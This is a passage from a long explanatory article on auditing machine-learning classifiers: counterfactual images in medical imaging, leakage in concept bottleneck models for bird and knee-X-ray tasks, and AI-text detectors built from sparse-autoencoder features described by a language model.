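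This tests prediction, though for only one cue, because the dermatologists' labels implied how the classifiers would respond to a new set of altered images, and the classifiers responded that way. A patient who photographs the same mole under a different lamp could therefore get a different result. DeGrave and colleagues advise regulators to check that test images cover the range of lighting, cameras and skin tones that a product will meet. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the auditors, told Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, that medical classifiers need this kind of vetting. The institute suggests also using the method in radiology and pathology.

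### MoPaDi and tissue slides

A tool for pathology followed in June 2026. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, call it MoPaDi, short for Morphing histoPathology Diffusion. One part of it turns a small patch of tissue into an embedding of 512 numbers, and a diffusion model turns embeddings back into images. A classifier then learns to predict something from the embeddings, such as the type of tumor. To make a counterfactual image, the program changes the embedding z to

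ẑ = z + 512 · α · d

and converts the result into an image. Here d is the direction in which the classifier's score for the target class rises fastest, and α sets how far to go. Raising α in small steps produces a series of images in which one kind of tissue gradually turns into another.

Žigutytė and colleagues tried this with a classifier that detects microsatellite instability, a genetic property of some colon cancers. Three pathologists compared 52 series of images. As the score for instability rose, the tumor's glands tended to disappear, cells grew in solid sheets and mucus increased, all of which fit earlier descriptions of these cancers. The classifier was mediocre, with an AUC of 0.73, so they treat the result as an audit of what it had learned, not as a discovery about the disease.

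Many of the generated images also changed colour. Hospitals stain tissue slightly differently, and a classifier can learn the staining as a shortcut. To measure how much the colour changes affected the classifier, the researchers combined each original image with its counterfactual in two ways, one with the original tissue structure and the new colours, and one with the new structure and the original colours. Changing both structure and colour raised the classifier's raw score for instability by a median of 8.9. Structure contributed about 7.4 of this and colour about 1.1. The split is approximate because the software that swaps colours does not separate them perfectly from structure.

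The features that stay the same in an altered image can be as informative as those that change. MoPaDi altered lung cancer patches from one major type to the other, and almost all of the altered patches changed the classifier's answer. But some of them still had features of the original type that a pathologist would not expect in the new one. The classifier's answer apparently did not depend on those features.

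MoPaDi explains only classifiers that use its own embeddings, so it could not directly test why the survival network gives the tumor-adipose feature a high score. It also needed a separate image model for each dataset. Pathologists recognised more than half of its images as generated.

### Changes the generator makes by itself

A counterfactual image depends on both what the classifier responds to and what the generator has learned to draw. In the retinal study, guidance from the ordinary network alone was too weak to add clear signs of disease to healthy eyes, but the diffusion model still removed signs of disease fairly well with it. Part of the "healthy" look therefore probably came from how the diffusion model had learned to draw retinas. The model also tended to smooth the areas it repaired, which may be why people found the healthy images easier to spot.

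The generator can also leave out signs of disease. Large bleeds and laser scars are signs of advanced diabetic retinopathy, but the training data contained few examples, and the generator hardly ever produced them. An auditor who looked only at the generated images could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores these signs.

How much a generated image differs from the original photograph depends on a setting that researchers choose. Ilanchezian and colleagues could adjust how closely their program kept to the original. With a strict setting, 27% of the images of diseased retinas that they tried to make look healthy did not change the classifier's answer. With a very loose setting, the damage disappeared but the vessels changed too. They chose a value in between, partly by looking at the images. DeGrave and colleagues also let their generator make larger changes until the differences were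 visible, so the number of cues that an audit finds depends partly on this choice. But when they retrained a generator from scratch, it changed the same attributes as before.

### Changes that nobody names

The skin audit counts only cues that a dermatologist noticed and could describe. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss patterns peculiar to AI systems. The counts also do not rank the cues by importance, because an obvious change with a small effect on the score might appear in more of the labels than a faint change with a large effect.

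The pathologists who judged MoPaDi's colon and lung images had less freedom because they chose from a checklist of known features. They could confirm that the classifier had learned something familiar, but they could not use the checklist to record a feature that had no name. In the retinal study, the adversarially trained network steered the generated images towards visible changes, so the images would mostly lack any invisible patterns that the ordinary network uses.

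Software can find some of the changes that experts overlook. Žigutytė and colleagues used a program to count six types of cell in the original and altered colon images, and to measure the size, shape and brightness of the nuclei. The share of immune cells rose with the instability score, which matches what pathologists know about these tumors. The brightness of the nuclei also changed, which was one reason the researchers went on to check the staining.

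## Bird species: classifiers built to pass through human concepts

For a concept bottleneck model, people list the concepts that matter for a task and label them in the training examples. The classifier has to predict these concepts before it predicts anything else. People therefore name the concepts before training, whereas a dermatologist comparing two generated images can only name the changes she happens to notice.

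In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tried this on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers had recorded which of 312 attributes, such as a red wing or a curved beak, each photograph showed.

### Two steps

The model works in two steps:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the photograph and g is a neural network that gives each concept a score. The second step, f, is a linear classifier that picks the species ŷ from the list of scores ĉ. The concept scores form a bottleneck because they are the only information about the bird that f receives.

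A concept like "red wing" is partly human-defined and partly learned. People chose the name and labelled examples, but the network learned how to measure a red wing from pixels, so what it measures may differ from what the name suggests.

The labels were also rough. Each came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and one worker might call a belly red where another called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the photographed crows were labeled as having black wings, all crows were. As a result, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if the bird's wings are hidden. They then kept only the 112 concepts present in at least ten species.

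### Three ways to train it

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two steps:

1. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from photographs, and f separately learns to predict the species from the concept labels. The two steps meet only when the model is in use.
2. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces, including its mistakes.
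3. In joint training, both learn at once. The program minimises the error on species plus λ times the error on concepts, where λ is a number the researchers choose. A small λ lets the network bend the concepts to get the species right.

The table compares these models with an ordinary network that predicts species directly from photographs. The researchers used a linear formula to estimate the concepts from that network's embedding.

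| Model | Species correct | Concepts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 90.7% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two methods. It did not reduce accuracy on a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. On a scale from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.42 for the joint model and 0.44 for an ordinary network.

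Concepts can also protect a model from some shortcuts. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with one kind of place for each species. For the test, they changed which place went with which species. The joint model still got nearly half of the birds wrong, but its accuracy of 51.8% was higher than the ordinary network's 37.3%. Several species share each concept, so a concept is less closely tied to one background than a species is.

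### One bird and one correction

Suppose that a model has only three concepts and two species, the American goldfinch and the yellow warbler. In an invented example, the photograph shows a goldfinch whose black wing is in bright light, so the network gives "black wing" a score of only 0.2. The second step has one weight per concept for each species, and the species with the higher total wins:

| Concept | Score | Goldfinch weight | Warbler weight |
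|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow breast | 0.9 | 1 | 3 |
| Black wing | 0.2 | 3 | −1 |
| Cone-shaped bill | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

The goldfinch's total is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.1 and the warbler's is 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5, so the model answers "yellow warbler". A birdwatcher sees that the wing is black and changes the score for black wings to 1, without needing to know what a goldfinch is. The goldfinch's total rises to 4.5, the warbler's falls to 1.7, and the model now gives the right answer.

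Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the network's scores with the labels in the dataset. They corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour corrected every wing-colour concept. Species accuracy improved substantially only after they had corrected several groups. On the knee X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

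The training method affected how much corrections helped. The independent model gained the most, because its second step was trained on true concept labels. Corrections made predictions slightly worse in one joint model for knees, which was trained with a very small λ.

Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they depend on the assumptions that people never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species look alike. The corrected values also came from the majority vote for the bird's species, so whoever supplied them in effect already knew the species, unlike a birdwatcher trying to identify it.

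### Corrections by real people

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had people make the corrections in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images using a concept model that was correct on 70% of them. Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts described the cards. Some players saw no concepts, some saw them, and some could also change them.

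Seven of the 12 clinicians made 93 changes to concept scores, and 14 of these changed the model's diagnosis. Of the 52 players who could make changes, only 23 did. Across the two studies, concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve accuracy. Being able to change the concepts often raised trust, sometimes when it was unwarranted. Twelve clinicians are too few to rule out a benefit, but the large gains came from simulations of someone who checks every concept and is always right.

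### What else a concept score can carry

A bird's wing is either red or not, but the network's score for "red wing" can be any number between 0 and 1. The network could give 0.91 to red-winged birds of one species and 0.97 to those of another. A person would read both scores as "yes", yet the second step can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage, because the score carries information that the concept does not contain. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), the extra information can be about the answer or about other concepts.

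In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct answer for both concepts was always "no". A classifier that relied on the concepts could only guess and would be right half the time. The concept model was right 69% of the time.

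The model's two steps were trained in sequence, so the first step learned nothing about odd and even. But its scores still varied with the overall shape of the digit, and the second step used that variation to tell odd digits from even ones. Someone reading the model's weights might have concluded that resemblance to a 4 helps to decide whether a digit is odd.

In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated properties were present, but the model had only two of them as concepts. A classifier given only the true values of those two can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the third property, with an AUC of about 0.75.

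Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested the knee model with one concept at a time. A classifier given a radiologist's true value for a single concept had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint model's error was only 0.44 to 0.50, close to its 0.42 with all ten concepts. Almost any one concept's score was enough for the joint model because that score contained a grade for the whole knee. The errors of independent and sequential models were much closer to those of the classifier given true values.

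Margeloiu and colleagues also made heat maps for the bird models. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" did not pick out the legs. The same happened with independent training. Heat maps are weak evidence, and the researchers admit that existing methods may not suit concept models, but later tests on the same birds support these findings.

Leakage undermines both of the model's advantages, which are that people can understand its concept scores and correct them. A person who reads "red wing: 0.97" doesn't know that the score also contains information about the species. If she corrects it to 1 or 0, she may erase information that the second step relied on, or unintentionally add evidence for a species.

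### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no and train the two steps independently. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Accuracy was high with the original scores but fell to about 50% with rounded ones, as it should when the concepts are unrelated.

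Rounding lowers performance more when the concepts are relevant but incomplete. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this approach lowers performance because the two steps cannot adapt to each other. In Koh and colleagues' results on CUB, independent training alone lowered performance by about 4 points compared with joint training.

Researchers disagree about whether yes/no concepts can leak information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* holds that, by definition, they cannot. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) had already warned that irrelevant yes/no concepts can still pass on unintended information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes/no concepts captured a surprising amount about images of digits. Rounding removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, but a long enough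 list of yes/no answers can still encode unintended information.

Another remedy adds unnamed units to hold the extra information, in the hope of keeping it out of the named ones. In the experiment with three properties, Mahinpei and colleagues added such a unit for the missing property, but it did not reliably learn that property, and the named concepts still leaked. They also tried making the concept scores uncorrelated, which failed because uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other in more complicated ways. Later versions add a separate yes/no channel. This recovers accuracy, but *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that it makes the model harder to interpret and correct.

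Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score. They are usually more accurate, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that the richer representation tends to increase leakage.

### Concept lists written by language models

Labelling 312 attributes in 11,788 photographs takes about 3.7 million judgements. Crowdworkers can do this for birds, but X-rays need radiologists, and most tasks have no concept labels. Good concepts can partly offset this work by reducing the amount of training data needed. On the knee X-rays, a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it.

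Label-free models replace the human labels with automatic ones. A language model writes the list of concepts, and a second model, trained to match pictures with text, scores how well each photograph fits each phrase. In *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026), GPT-4 is asked for "the most important features for recognizing something as a" given class and, in a separate prompt, for the things most commonly seen around it. A program then deletes phrases that are over 30 characters long, too similar to the name of a class, or a poor match for the images. The second prompt encourages shortcuts, since the things commonly seen around a duck include a pond.

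The quality of the concept list matters most for unusual classes. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), a list written by GPT-3 gave 74.31% accuracy on CUB. A list from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, gave 2.19%, because ConceptNet had no concepts for birds such as the groove-billed ani. The two lists did almost equally well on everyday objects.

Good species predictions do not show that the concepts are right. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, gave several models the same 112 bird concepts and compared their scores with human labels. The species score below is F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect:

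| Source of concept labels | Species F1 | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Label-free model (CLIP) | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Model that also locates each concept (Grounding DINO) | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The label-free model identified species almost as accurately as the model with human labels, but its concept scores hardly matched the concepts they were named after. Its explanations would therefore show readers familiar words beside numbers that measure something else. The exact AUC of 0.25 is odd, because it would normally mean worse than guessing, but the gap between the models is too large to dismiss.

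Another variant first finds features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an embedding as a few active features, and then looks for names for those features.

### How many concepts people can use

Even accurate concepts don't help people if there are too many to read. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this with 125 people recruited online. Each person looked at photographs of places, such as bedrooms, and marked which concepts on a list were present. The study software used these marks to calculate a score for each of four possible answers, and the person picked the one they thought the classifier had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each answer instead of concepts.

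| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people found | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Correct predictions of the classifier's answer | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

In the last row, the answer with the highest score on the screen counts as the person's prediction for the concept groups. Guessing would give 25%. The researchers picked only photographs for which the true concepts led to the classifier's answer, so the errors came from people missing concepts or seeing ones that were not there. The concepts were barely more useful than a page of examples, and people given 32 concepts took four times as long.

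When participants were asked how many concepts they would want, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. Birdwatchers might be able to handle more when looking at birds, but CUB has 112 concepts, and some label-free models use thousands.

A model may not need that many. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, rank the concepts before training so that each new one adds as much information as possible to the earlier ones. "Red breast" and "red chest" would each help to identify a robin, but the second adds almost nothing to the first. They report that a sequentially trained version stays accurate when it uses only the first few concepts, which would leave people with fewer to read or correct. But 16 yes/no answers can distinguish 65,536 species, so high accuracy with a short list doesn't show that the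 network used the parts of the bird that the list names.

Another result from Ramaswamy and colleagues strengthens this doubt. They trained simple classifiers on a network's embeddings to recognise the CUB concepts, and compared their scores with an existing model's scores for recognising species. The median score was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. If species are so much easier to recognise than wing colours, a network may identify the species first and then fill in the concepts that usually go with it.

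### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues looked for evidence of this in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026). They first trained classifiers on the crowdworkers' original labels for each photograph, without the photographs themselves. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds. But a joint concept model identified 72.6% and a concept embedding model 76.9%, supposedly from the same 112 concepts.

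The original labels contain mistakes, and an image can show shades of colour that a yes/no label omits, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling. But the majority vote explains much of the difference. The species-wide labels agree with the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A network that predicted only the features visible in each photograph should therefore agree with the species-wide labels about 82% of the time, or somewhat more if many of the mismatches are crowdworkers' errors. The joint model agreed 94.8% of the time, apparently because it had learned to predict features that the photograph does not show, such as a wing bar, when birds of that species usually have them.

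Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the photograph the network could use for each concept score. When each score could draw on the whole photograph, a linear classifier identified the species from the scores with 72% accuracy. When each score had to come from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, this fell to 43%, not far above what the original labels support. Some of the loss is a real drawback of using patches too small for judging a bird's shape, and concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4%. Adding joint training raised species accuracy to 55% but reduced concept accuracy to 70.6%.

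Small patches also let us check where each score comes from. The patch with the highest score was near the head 80% of the time for concepts about the head, but near the body only 18% of the time for concepts about the body. This was because the network usually relied on the head, which is the best guide to the species. Training on the labels for individual photographs raised the body figure to 46% but lowered species accuracy to 25%.

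The concept embedding model had a different problem. Blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A person could not have told from the concept scores why the prediction changed.

The accuracy gap therefore depends on what a concept model has to do. A model that only displays concept scores loses a few points compared with an ordinary network. On CUB, a model whose scores contain little more than the labelled concepts loses around 40 points, if its 43% is compared with the 82.5% of Koh and colleagues' ordinary network.

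### Whether leakage is solved

Debole and colleagues concluded in 2025 that leakage "remains an open problem". *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes the newest candidate solution, a model that represents how concepts depend on each other. In one test, the researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training photographs, so that the labels no longer gave any information about the bird, and retrained the model. Any model that still does well after this must be getting its information some other way. The new model showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one, while a label-free model leaked strongly. Neither test checks whether the score for a red wing depends on the wing in the photograph.

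Different measures of leakage can also give different impressions. Debole and colleagues, using another measure, found almost no leakage in a label-free model on CUB (0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1) but a good deal on photographs of celebrities (0.53). *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one had almost no leakage because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Choosing by leakage score alone would therefore have favored the model whose concepts explain the least.

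Others doubt that leakage should be eliminated. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. An independently trained model with only 22 of the bird concepts identified 47.6% of the species, while a model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units identified 73.3%.

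The second model could still make good use of corrections because its training penalized it for getting the species wrong when all the concepts had their true values. It also used the named concepts in much the same way as the first model. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts, compared with 4.5 for two copies of the first model. Espinosa Zarlenga sees no reason to prefer a less accurate model whose explanations are just as incomplete.

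That is persuasive to a birdwatcher, who wants the right species and a way to correct mistakes. It is less persuasive to an auditor, because the 500 unnamed units account for almost 26 points of accuracy and could encode any shortcut, including the background. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but points out that they affect all neural networks. An auditor would have to look for them as in any other network, for example by pasting the birds onto new backgrounds.

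## AI-text detectors: learned features described by a language model

A concept bottleneck model can use only the concepts that people list before training. Researchers can also name features after a network has learned them. A network may have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe one by one, so a language model usually writes the descriptions.

Detectors of AI-written text are a natural place to try this, because someone wrongly accused of using AI has little defence if nobody knows why the detector flagged their writing. Schools run these detectors on essays, conferences on peer reviews, and employers on job applications. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of detector: one that uses human-defined features of style, one that is an ordinary neural network, and one that uses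 learned features with written descriptions.

The style features come from gram2vec, a program that measures more than 930 properties of a text, such as how often each punctuation mark, part of speech, emoji or function word (like "the" or "of") occurs. A linear classifier gives each property a weight. The network is Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, which the researchers trained further to tell human from AI text. All the detectors learned from the same 610,767 English texts, written by people and 39 language models. The texts include forum posts, student essays, news and Wikipedia articles.

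### How a sparse autoencoder splits up an embedding

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an embedding for each token at every layer. A single number in an embedding seldom has a clear meaning, because the network's features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It turns the embedding x into a much longer list h, in which almost every number is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

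h = σ(W₁x + b₁), then x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Here σ is a simple fixed function, as in any network layer, and training sets the weights W and the constants b. Each number in h is the value of one feature. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt embedding. The second is the sum of the feature values, multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the rebuilt embedding less accurate.

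Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three features, which stand for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the embedding by giving the first feature a value of 3 and the second a value of 4, or by giving the third a value of 5 and leaving the others at zero. Both ways are exact, but training favours the second because its values add up to 5 instead of 7. If the model always represents a polite refusal by something close to (3, 4), the third feature will then represent polite refusals.

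Researchers hope that a rarely active feature will have a single meaning that people can recognise, but nothing in the formula refers to meaning, so they have to check this separately.

Dugan and colleagues used autoencoders with 16,384 features at each of four layers of the network, or 65,536 in all. A feature's value for a whole text is its highest value at any token. They built three versions:

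- The ready-made version uses autoencoders that Google had already released for the original Gemma model.
- The adapted version uses the same autoencoders after further training on texts from the detection task. The Gemma model itself stays as it was.
- The translated version uses autoencoders trained on the embeddings of the fine-tuned detector, so its features should be the ones that this detector uses.

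### Writing a description and scoring it

For each feature, the researchers then ran this procedure:

1. Sort the training texts into groups by how strongly they activate the feature, with one group for texts that don't activate it at all.
2. Take ten texts from across the groups. Cut each down to a snippet around its most active token, and mark the words where the feature is active.
3. Show the snippets to a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and ask for a description of at most 20 words.
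4. Give the same language model the description and marked snippets from 50 texts, and ask it to guess which group each snippet came from.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the guesses and the true groups. This is the description's score.

Suppose five snippets belong to groups 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the language model predicts 0, 2, 1, 3 and 4, it has swapped two neighbours and the score is 0.9. If it predicts 2, 0, 1, 4 and 3, the score is 0.6. Dugan and colleagues kept only features that scored at least 0.7, so they would keep the feature in the first case but not the second. About half of the ready-made features passed, as did two thirds of the adapted ones and a quarter of the translated ones.

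A logistic regression then gave each remaining feature a weight. The researchers penalised large weights so heavily that most became zero. With the adapted features, only about 100 contribute to the result for a typical text. The researchers also built an interface that highlights the words that activate each feature. Beside the text, it lists each feature's description, how much it contributed, and how often it occurred in human and AI training texts.

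The score resembles the fair test of a description, but the same language model writes the description and sorts the inputs, and it sees the marked words. Dugan and colleagues report no test with people. Their filter therefore keeps features whose descriptions Gemini can apply, and a person may understand some of these descriptions differently or not at all. One translated feature that is active in most texts has the description "words and phrases that contribute to a descriptive or observational narrative style". Two teachers using this description would probably mark different words in the same essay.

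The descriptions also tend to be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on the name "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset follows "Hello", the language model will probably describe the feature as the name "Tom", and the description will get a perfect score because no snippet contradicts it. To see how common this is, the researchers asked language models to turn some of the descriptions into search patterns, then compared what the patterns found with where the features were active. About half of the descriptions matched almost perfectly, while the rest also covered text that did not activate the feature, to varying degrees. This check was informal and also relied on language models, so the true share of overly broad descriptions could be higher or lower.

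### Familiar and unfamiliar texts

The table compares the detectors on texts like those in training and on a held-out set of 73,941 texts. The held-out set comes mostly from other sources and includes English-test essays and human writing that a language model has polished or expanded. The last column gives the share of AI texts in the held-out set that each detector catches while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the human texts. All three versions with described features use the filter.

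| Detector | AUC, familiar texts | AUC, held-out texts | AI texts caught, held-out texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style features | 0.819 | 0.777 | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned network | 0.998 | 0.856 | 53.2% |
| Ready-made features | 0.952 | 0.882 | 61.3% |
| Adapted features | 0.969 | 0.953 | 89.2% |
| Translated features | 0.992 | 0.824 | 49.1% |

On familiar texts, the network is nearly perfect and far ahead of the style features. On held-out texts, it loses most of that lead, and the adapted features do much better than both. Even so, a teacher who ran this detector on 200 honest essays at that setting could expect it to wrongly flag about ten.

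The best readable detector doesn't explain the network, because its features come from the Gemma model before it was trained to detect AI text. The translated detector was meant to explain the network, and it fails on unfamiliar texts as the network does, which a good translation should. But two classifiers can have similar AUCs and still make different decisions, as the jet classifiers in particle physics showed, and Dugan and colleagues do not report how often the network and its translation agree on individual texts.

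Dugan and colleagues suspect that the original model's features are better because a language model already learns to separate AI text from human text from its enormous training data. Training the whole network on one collection of texts may then fit it too closely to the language models and sources in that collection. Their figures are consistent with this, since the translated features predict the answer better than the others on familiar texts but no better on unfamiliar ones.

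The adapted features' lead over the fine-tuned network varies by test, however. On RAID, another benchmark, the features had an AUC of 0.945 and the network had 0.936. ReMoDetect, an existing detector that was not trained on the researchers' texts, also beat the network on the held-out set, with an AUC of 0.916. The researchers warn that their training and test data share some kinds of text, such as Wikipedia articles and scientific abstracts, so even the held-out results may be somewhat too high.

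The style features are weak partly because the classifier is linear. Boosted trees, which can combine features, raise their AUC to 0.931 on familiar texts and 0.815 on held-out ones. People can still read each feature, but can no longer follow how the classifier combines them. Boosted trees help the adapted features little, raising their AUC only from 0.969 to 0.983 on familiar texts and leaving it about the same on held-out ones.

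The filter only slightly lowers the AUC on held-out texts for the adapted features, which is 0.959 without the filter. It lowers the AUC for the ready-made features more, from 0.942 to 0.882. With either set, a detector can lose accuracy because a language model failed to describe some of its useful features.

### Rewriting a text to remove one feature

Dugan and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions predict what the detector will do. They took 500 human and 500 AI texts from each of two collections, the general texts and a set of peer reviews. For each of up to 50 active features per text, they gave Gemini the feature's description and asked it to rewrite the text without that feature, changing as little else as possible. Then they ran the detector again on the rewritten text.

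Because the classifier is linear, the expected change is easy to calculate. Removing a feature should remove its contribution to the score and leave everything else alone. The table shows the rank correlation between the expected and actual changes across features, and in brackets the share of features for which the score moved in the expected direction:

| Features | General texts | Peer reviews |
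|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | 0.41 (60%) | 0.81 (89%) |
| Adapted | 0.54 (81%) | 0.80 (92%) |
| Translated | 0.62 (73%) | 0.80 (99%) |

The peer-review results are good. For example, one translated feature responds to the word "paper" and counts as evidence of a human author. The predicted shift in the detector's score towards AI without this feature was 0.219, and the actual shift after Gemini rewrote the reviews was 0.229. Higher-scoring descriptions also led to better predictions. In one version, the correlation was 0.78 for the lowest-scoring quarter of the features and 0.87 for the highest-scoring quarter.

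On general texts the predictions are much weaker, and for the ready-made features the predicted direction is right only slightly more often than chance. Many of the common features there concern punctuation and the ends of sentences, which can't be removed without spoiling the text. One is described as "punctuation marks like periods and apostrophes". Removing it should have lowered the AI score by 0.374, but the score rose by 0.122. Gemini's edit barely changed the feature itself and shifted the other features by an average of 22% of their usual values, so a failure like this may be due to a clumsy edit rather than a wrong description.

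This tests prediction directly, so it deserves considerable weight. Its weakness is that Gemini wrote the descriptions, scored them and made the edits. For the edits, it received keywords and a longer explanation as well as the short description. The test therefore can't show whether the short description means the same thing to people as it does to Gemini. Dugan and colleagues also found that rewriting whole texts to remove the listed features changed many verdicts, which suggests that the lists include much of what the detectors use.

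### Peer reviews that are too easy to recognise

The collection of peer reviews contains 106,413 reviews that people wrote for two AI conferences between 2016 and 2024, along with reviews of the same papers by language models. Every detector that the researchers trained on it, including the one with style features, had an AUC that rounds to 1.00 on reviews from the same language model. They took this as a sign that the AI reviews contained some giveaway, and they read the descriptions to find it. These are some of the strongest features in the translated detectors:

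| Description (shortened) | Evidence for | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headings | GPT-4o | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "potential" | GPT-4o | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| Opening square bracket | Llama | 7 | 22,541 |
| The word "thorough" | Llama | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "Seem" or "seems", used for an opinion | A person | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | A person | 78,205 | 10,209 |
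| Closing parenthesis followed by a full stop | A person | 45,779 | 30 |

Anyone can check a review for features like these. The researchers had tried to prevent the first one. Many conferences divide the review form into sections, so the researchers put the same kind of bold heading above each section of every review, whether a person or a language model had written it. GPT-4o apparently added its own headings inside the sections.

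Being readable doesn't make such a feature valid, and the same was true of "george" in the spam filter. Frequent use of the word "thorough" may be a lasting trait of one language model, while a heading style could disappear as soon as a conference changes its form or its instructions. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting quirk can be a fair clue if a language model shows it in many settings, and they would let whoever runs the detector decide case by case. Readable features make that decision possible, but whoever makes it still needs texts from other settings to know how widely the quirk occurs.

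The researchers partly tested this by training detectors on GPT-4o's reviews and trying them on reviews by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The style features caught 99.7% of Claude's reviews, the adapted features 99.9%, the fine-tuned network 96.9% and the translated features only 73.9%. On this narrow task, using human-defined features reduced accuracy very little, and the translated features generalised worst.

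Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a similar flaw in another collection of human and AI texts. A single autoencoder feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. The researchers regard this as an accident of the dataset. They were also able to find it without the autoencoder, by running an ordinary linear classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that its score was highest on punctuation too.

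The adapted detector for general texts also has shortcuts, although it did best on unfamiliar data. One of its strongest signs of a human author is the digit in "URL_0", a placeholder that presumably replaced a link in the training texts. Another is a comma immediately after a line break. A student's essay is unlikely to contain either, so these features would not help a student whom the detector wrongly suspects.

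### One verdict that rests on one description

Dugan and colleagues print several complete verdicts, including one that shows how much can depend on a single description. The text, written by a Llama model, discusses a newborn baby's blood tests. The adapted detector, using a stricter filter than in the tables above, scored the evidence for AI authorship at +3.10 and the evidence for human authorship at −1.54. Adding the detector's constant brought the total to +2.14, which corresponds to an 89% probability that the text is AI-written.

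One feature contributed +2.10 of this, and without it the probability would be about 51%. Its description, which passed the filter with a score of 0.859, is about "filler text commonly used by ai language models when declining personal questions". The highlighted words in this text include "Please note that". The verdict is correct, and language models may well use that phrase more than people do, but people use it too. Somebody who read only the description would look for a refusal.

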